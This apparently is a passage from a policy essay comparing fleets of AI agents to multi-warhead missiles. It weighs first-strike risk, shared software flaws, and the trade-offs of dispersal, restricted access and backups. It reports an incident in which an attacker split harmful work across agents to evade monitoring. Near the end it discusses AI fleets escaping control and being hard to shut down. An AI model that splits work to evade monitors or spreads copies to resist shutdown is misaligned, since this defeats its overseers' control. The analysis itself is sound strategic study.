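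The number of shots is just as hard to count. A missile uses up a warhead on each target, but an agent can move on to another target. One flaw may also work against every machine with the same software until its users install a patch. If all 1,000 agents relied on the same flaw, a single patch could block all their attacks, although the agents would still be running. If the agents were split evenly among ten flaws, that patch would block the attacks of only 100. The number of agents that share a flaw may matter more here than the number that share a building.

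A shared flaw also makes the results of an attack less predictable. If each of 1,000 attacks had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the number that succeeded would almost certainly be between 250 and 350. But if they all used the same method against similar defences, nearly all might succeed or nearly all might fail. Bunn and Tsipis worried about a similar bias in missile attacks.

Finally, nobody knows the kill probabilities. Analysts who disagreed about the vulnerability of silos had data from test flights and blast measurements. Succeeding in three of ten attempts on one simulated network does not establish a 0.3 probability of success against a real network with alert defenders. The chance of stopping a fleet of agents by sabotage is also unknown, and Wildeford and Delaney describe such sabotage as theoretical.

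This uncertainty could discourage a first strike. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a government confident that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. Fearon adds that governments that fear hidden intruders in their own systems will trust their plans less, which might make both sides slightly more cautious.

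The argument is weaker for attacks that put little of the attacker's own strength at risk. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, points out that a low chance of success deters only if the attacker stands to lose something by trying, and that some ways of attacking AI systems would risk very little. Mueller also suggests that a country losing the race might gladly accept a loss if its opponent lost more. A missile attack uses up warheads even if it fails, but a failed cyberattack may leave the attacker about as strong as before, unless the victim discovers who was responsible and retaliates.

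### Spreading, restricting and copying

A country could make a fleet of agents less like a MIRVed missile by spreading it over more sites, restricting what each agent can reach, or keeping backups. Spreading the fleet is like putting the same warheads in more silos, and restricting each agent's reach is like removing warheads from a missile, known as downloading. Backups have no close counterpart in de-MIRVing, but they directly address the fourth property because the owner no longer loses everything when a site is lost.

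#### More sites

RAND writers have already proposed spreading AI systems out, though mainly with a country's whole AI industry in mind. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of that industry and building in redundancy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the technology develops.

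A rival could probably count the largest data centres, but it would have trouble finding small ones or telling how many agents each one ran. Verification matters less for spreading agents across sites than for most forms of arms control, because the owner benefits even if its rival does nothing. An owner with enough free chips at one site could quickly move the agents back there, but this would be a minor worry because it would mainly make the owner easier to attack.

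But spreading the agents across sites does not reduce what they can do to others. In the ten-site example the country still has 1,000 agents, just as Carter's shelters would have left Soviet silos no safer. Mueller thinks this concern is limited, because most ways of protecting an AI industry add little offensive power. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see hardening as a drastic escalation. Both can be right, depending on what the rival believes the country is protecting. A rival that sees mostly hospital records and office software will worry less than one that sees agents preparing to attack it.

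Spreading assets out also costs money, as it did with missiles. Mueller expects duplicated investment and tighter security to make AI companies less efficient, and expects private companies to resist unless they are convinced of the need. Much of the money is spent before any attack, and it may be wasted if one important weakness is left uncovered, since the enemy can choose where to strike.

#### Narrower access

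Of the three changes, restricting what each agent may reach is the closest to de-MIRVing. If each agent can act on only one system, the fleet threatens fewer targets, and an enemy gains less by destroying the data centre. The restriction would barely hinder some work. Carlini's 16 agents worked on one shared codebase, and confining them to it would probably not have stopped them from writing the compiler. The restriction would be a greater problem for a fleet that has to search many databases.

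Other countries, however, would have great difficulty checking such a limit. Flight tests and inspections gave evidence of how many warheads a missile carried, but an agent's permissions are software settings that could be changed the day after an inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is a poor subject for arms control in general because its civilian and military uses are often identical. A government would therefore have to expose economic and military secrets to prove what its systems were doing.

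Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. The rings that START II required in converted SS-18 silos had a similar purpose. Separate hardware would make a limit on reach easier to trust than a promise about settings, but it would not prevent a country from running its military agents on civilian machines unless the machines themselves blocked them.

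The speed of reversal is an even greater problem. Adding warheads to American submarine missiles would take many months, but an operator could give 1,000 agents wider access in minutes. A country that trusted its rival's limit would have almost no time to respond, and in a crisis each side might expect the other to lift its limits immediately. Canavan studied, over several steps, the case in which one side adds warheads while the other keeps single warheads. With agents, the equivalent change could happen in a single step.

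A treaty that limited only what each agent could reach might also fail to limit what agents could do together by passing information to one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone. In the GTG-1002 incident, an attacker divided harmful work into smaller tasks across a system of agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. START II did not have this problem because ten single-warhead missiles can hit no more targets than one missile with ten warheads.

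#### Backups

An owner that has a backup of its model, and chips elsewhere to run it, has less reason to use its agents before an attack. Without those chips, the backup is no more use in a crisis than a warhead in storage. The owner also needs copies of whatever the agents had learnt or prepared. Backups would do little for a fleet whose value depended on a few secret software flaws, because a backup cannot restore a flaw once the software's maker has patched it.

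A rival could not verify how many backup copies existed. The copies could still reassure their owner, who knows about them, but they would discourage a disarming attack only if the rival also believed in them, and showing that they exist might help an enemy find them. Removing backups under an agreement would be harder still, because a file is far easier to hide than a missile and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

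Backups do not reduce the threat to others, and in one respect they increase it, because a rival under attack can no longer stop the agents by destroying their data centre. This is a serious objection for supporters of MAIM, whose plan depends on projects that rivals can disable. Mueller describes the general conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

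#### Stopping a dispersed fleet

Dispersing missiles was expensive, but dispersing AI agents carries a different risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI systems may find ways to escape human control, while nuclear weapons stay inert unless somebody uses them. If a fleet of agents begins to do harm, because its owner has lost control or an intruder has taken over, someone must stop it at every site where it runs. Dispersal and backups make the fleet harder for an enemy to attack, but also harder to shut down. A responder who shuts down nine of ten sites may leave 100 agents running, and a surviving copy of the model could be used to start more.

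Narrower access has the opposite effect. Each agent can do less damage before someone stops it, although the number of agents to stop stays the same. Operators therefore have a reason to restrict their own agents even without a treaty or trust in a rival. The United States set a partial precedent when it decided to put single warheads on its Minuteman missiles. But it could rely on its submarines, and a country that restricted its agents would also need other ways to defend itself.

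An owner could also spread a fleet widely and keep one command that stops it everywhere. But this would create the same weakness as a single controlling account, because an enemy who obtained the command could disable the whole fleet with one action. Requiring several people at different sites to approve a shutdown would make theft of the command less dangerous, but it would also slow the shutdown of agents that were already doing harm.
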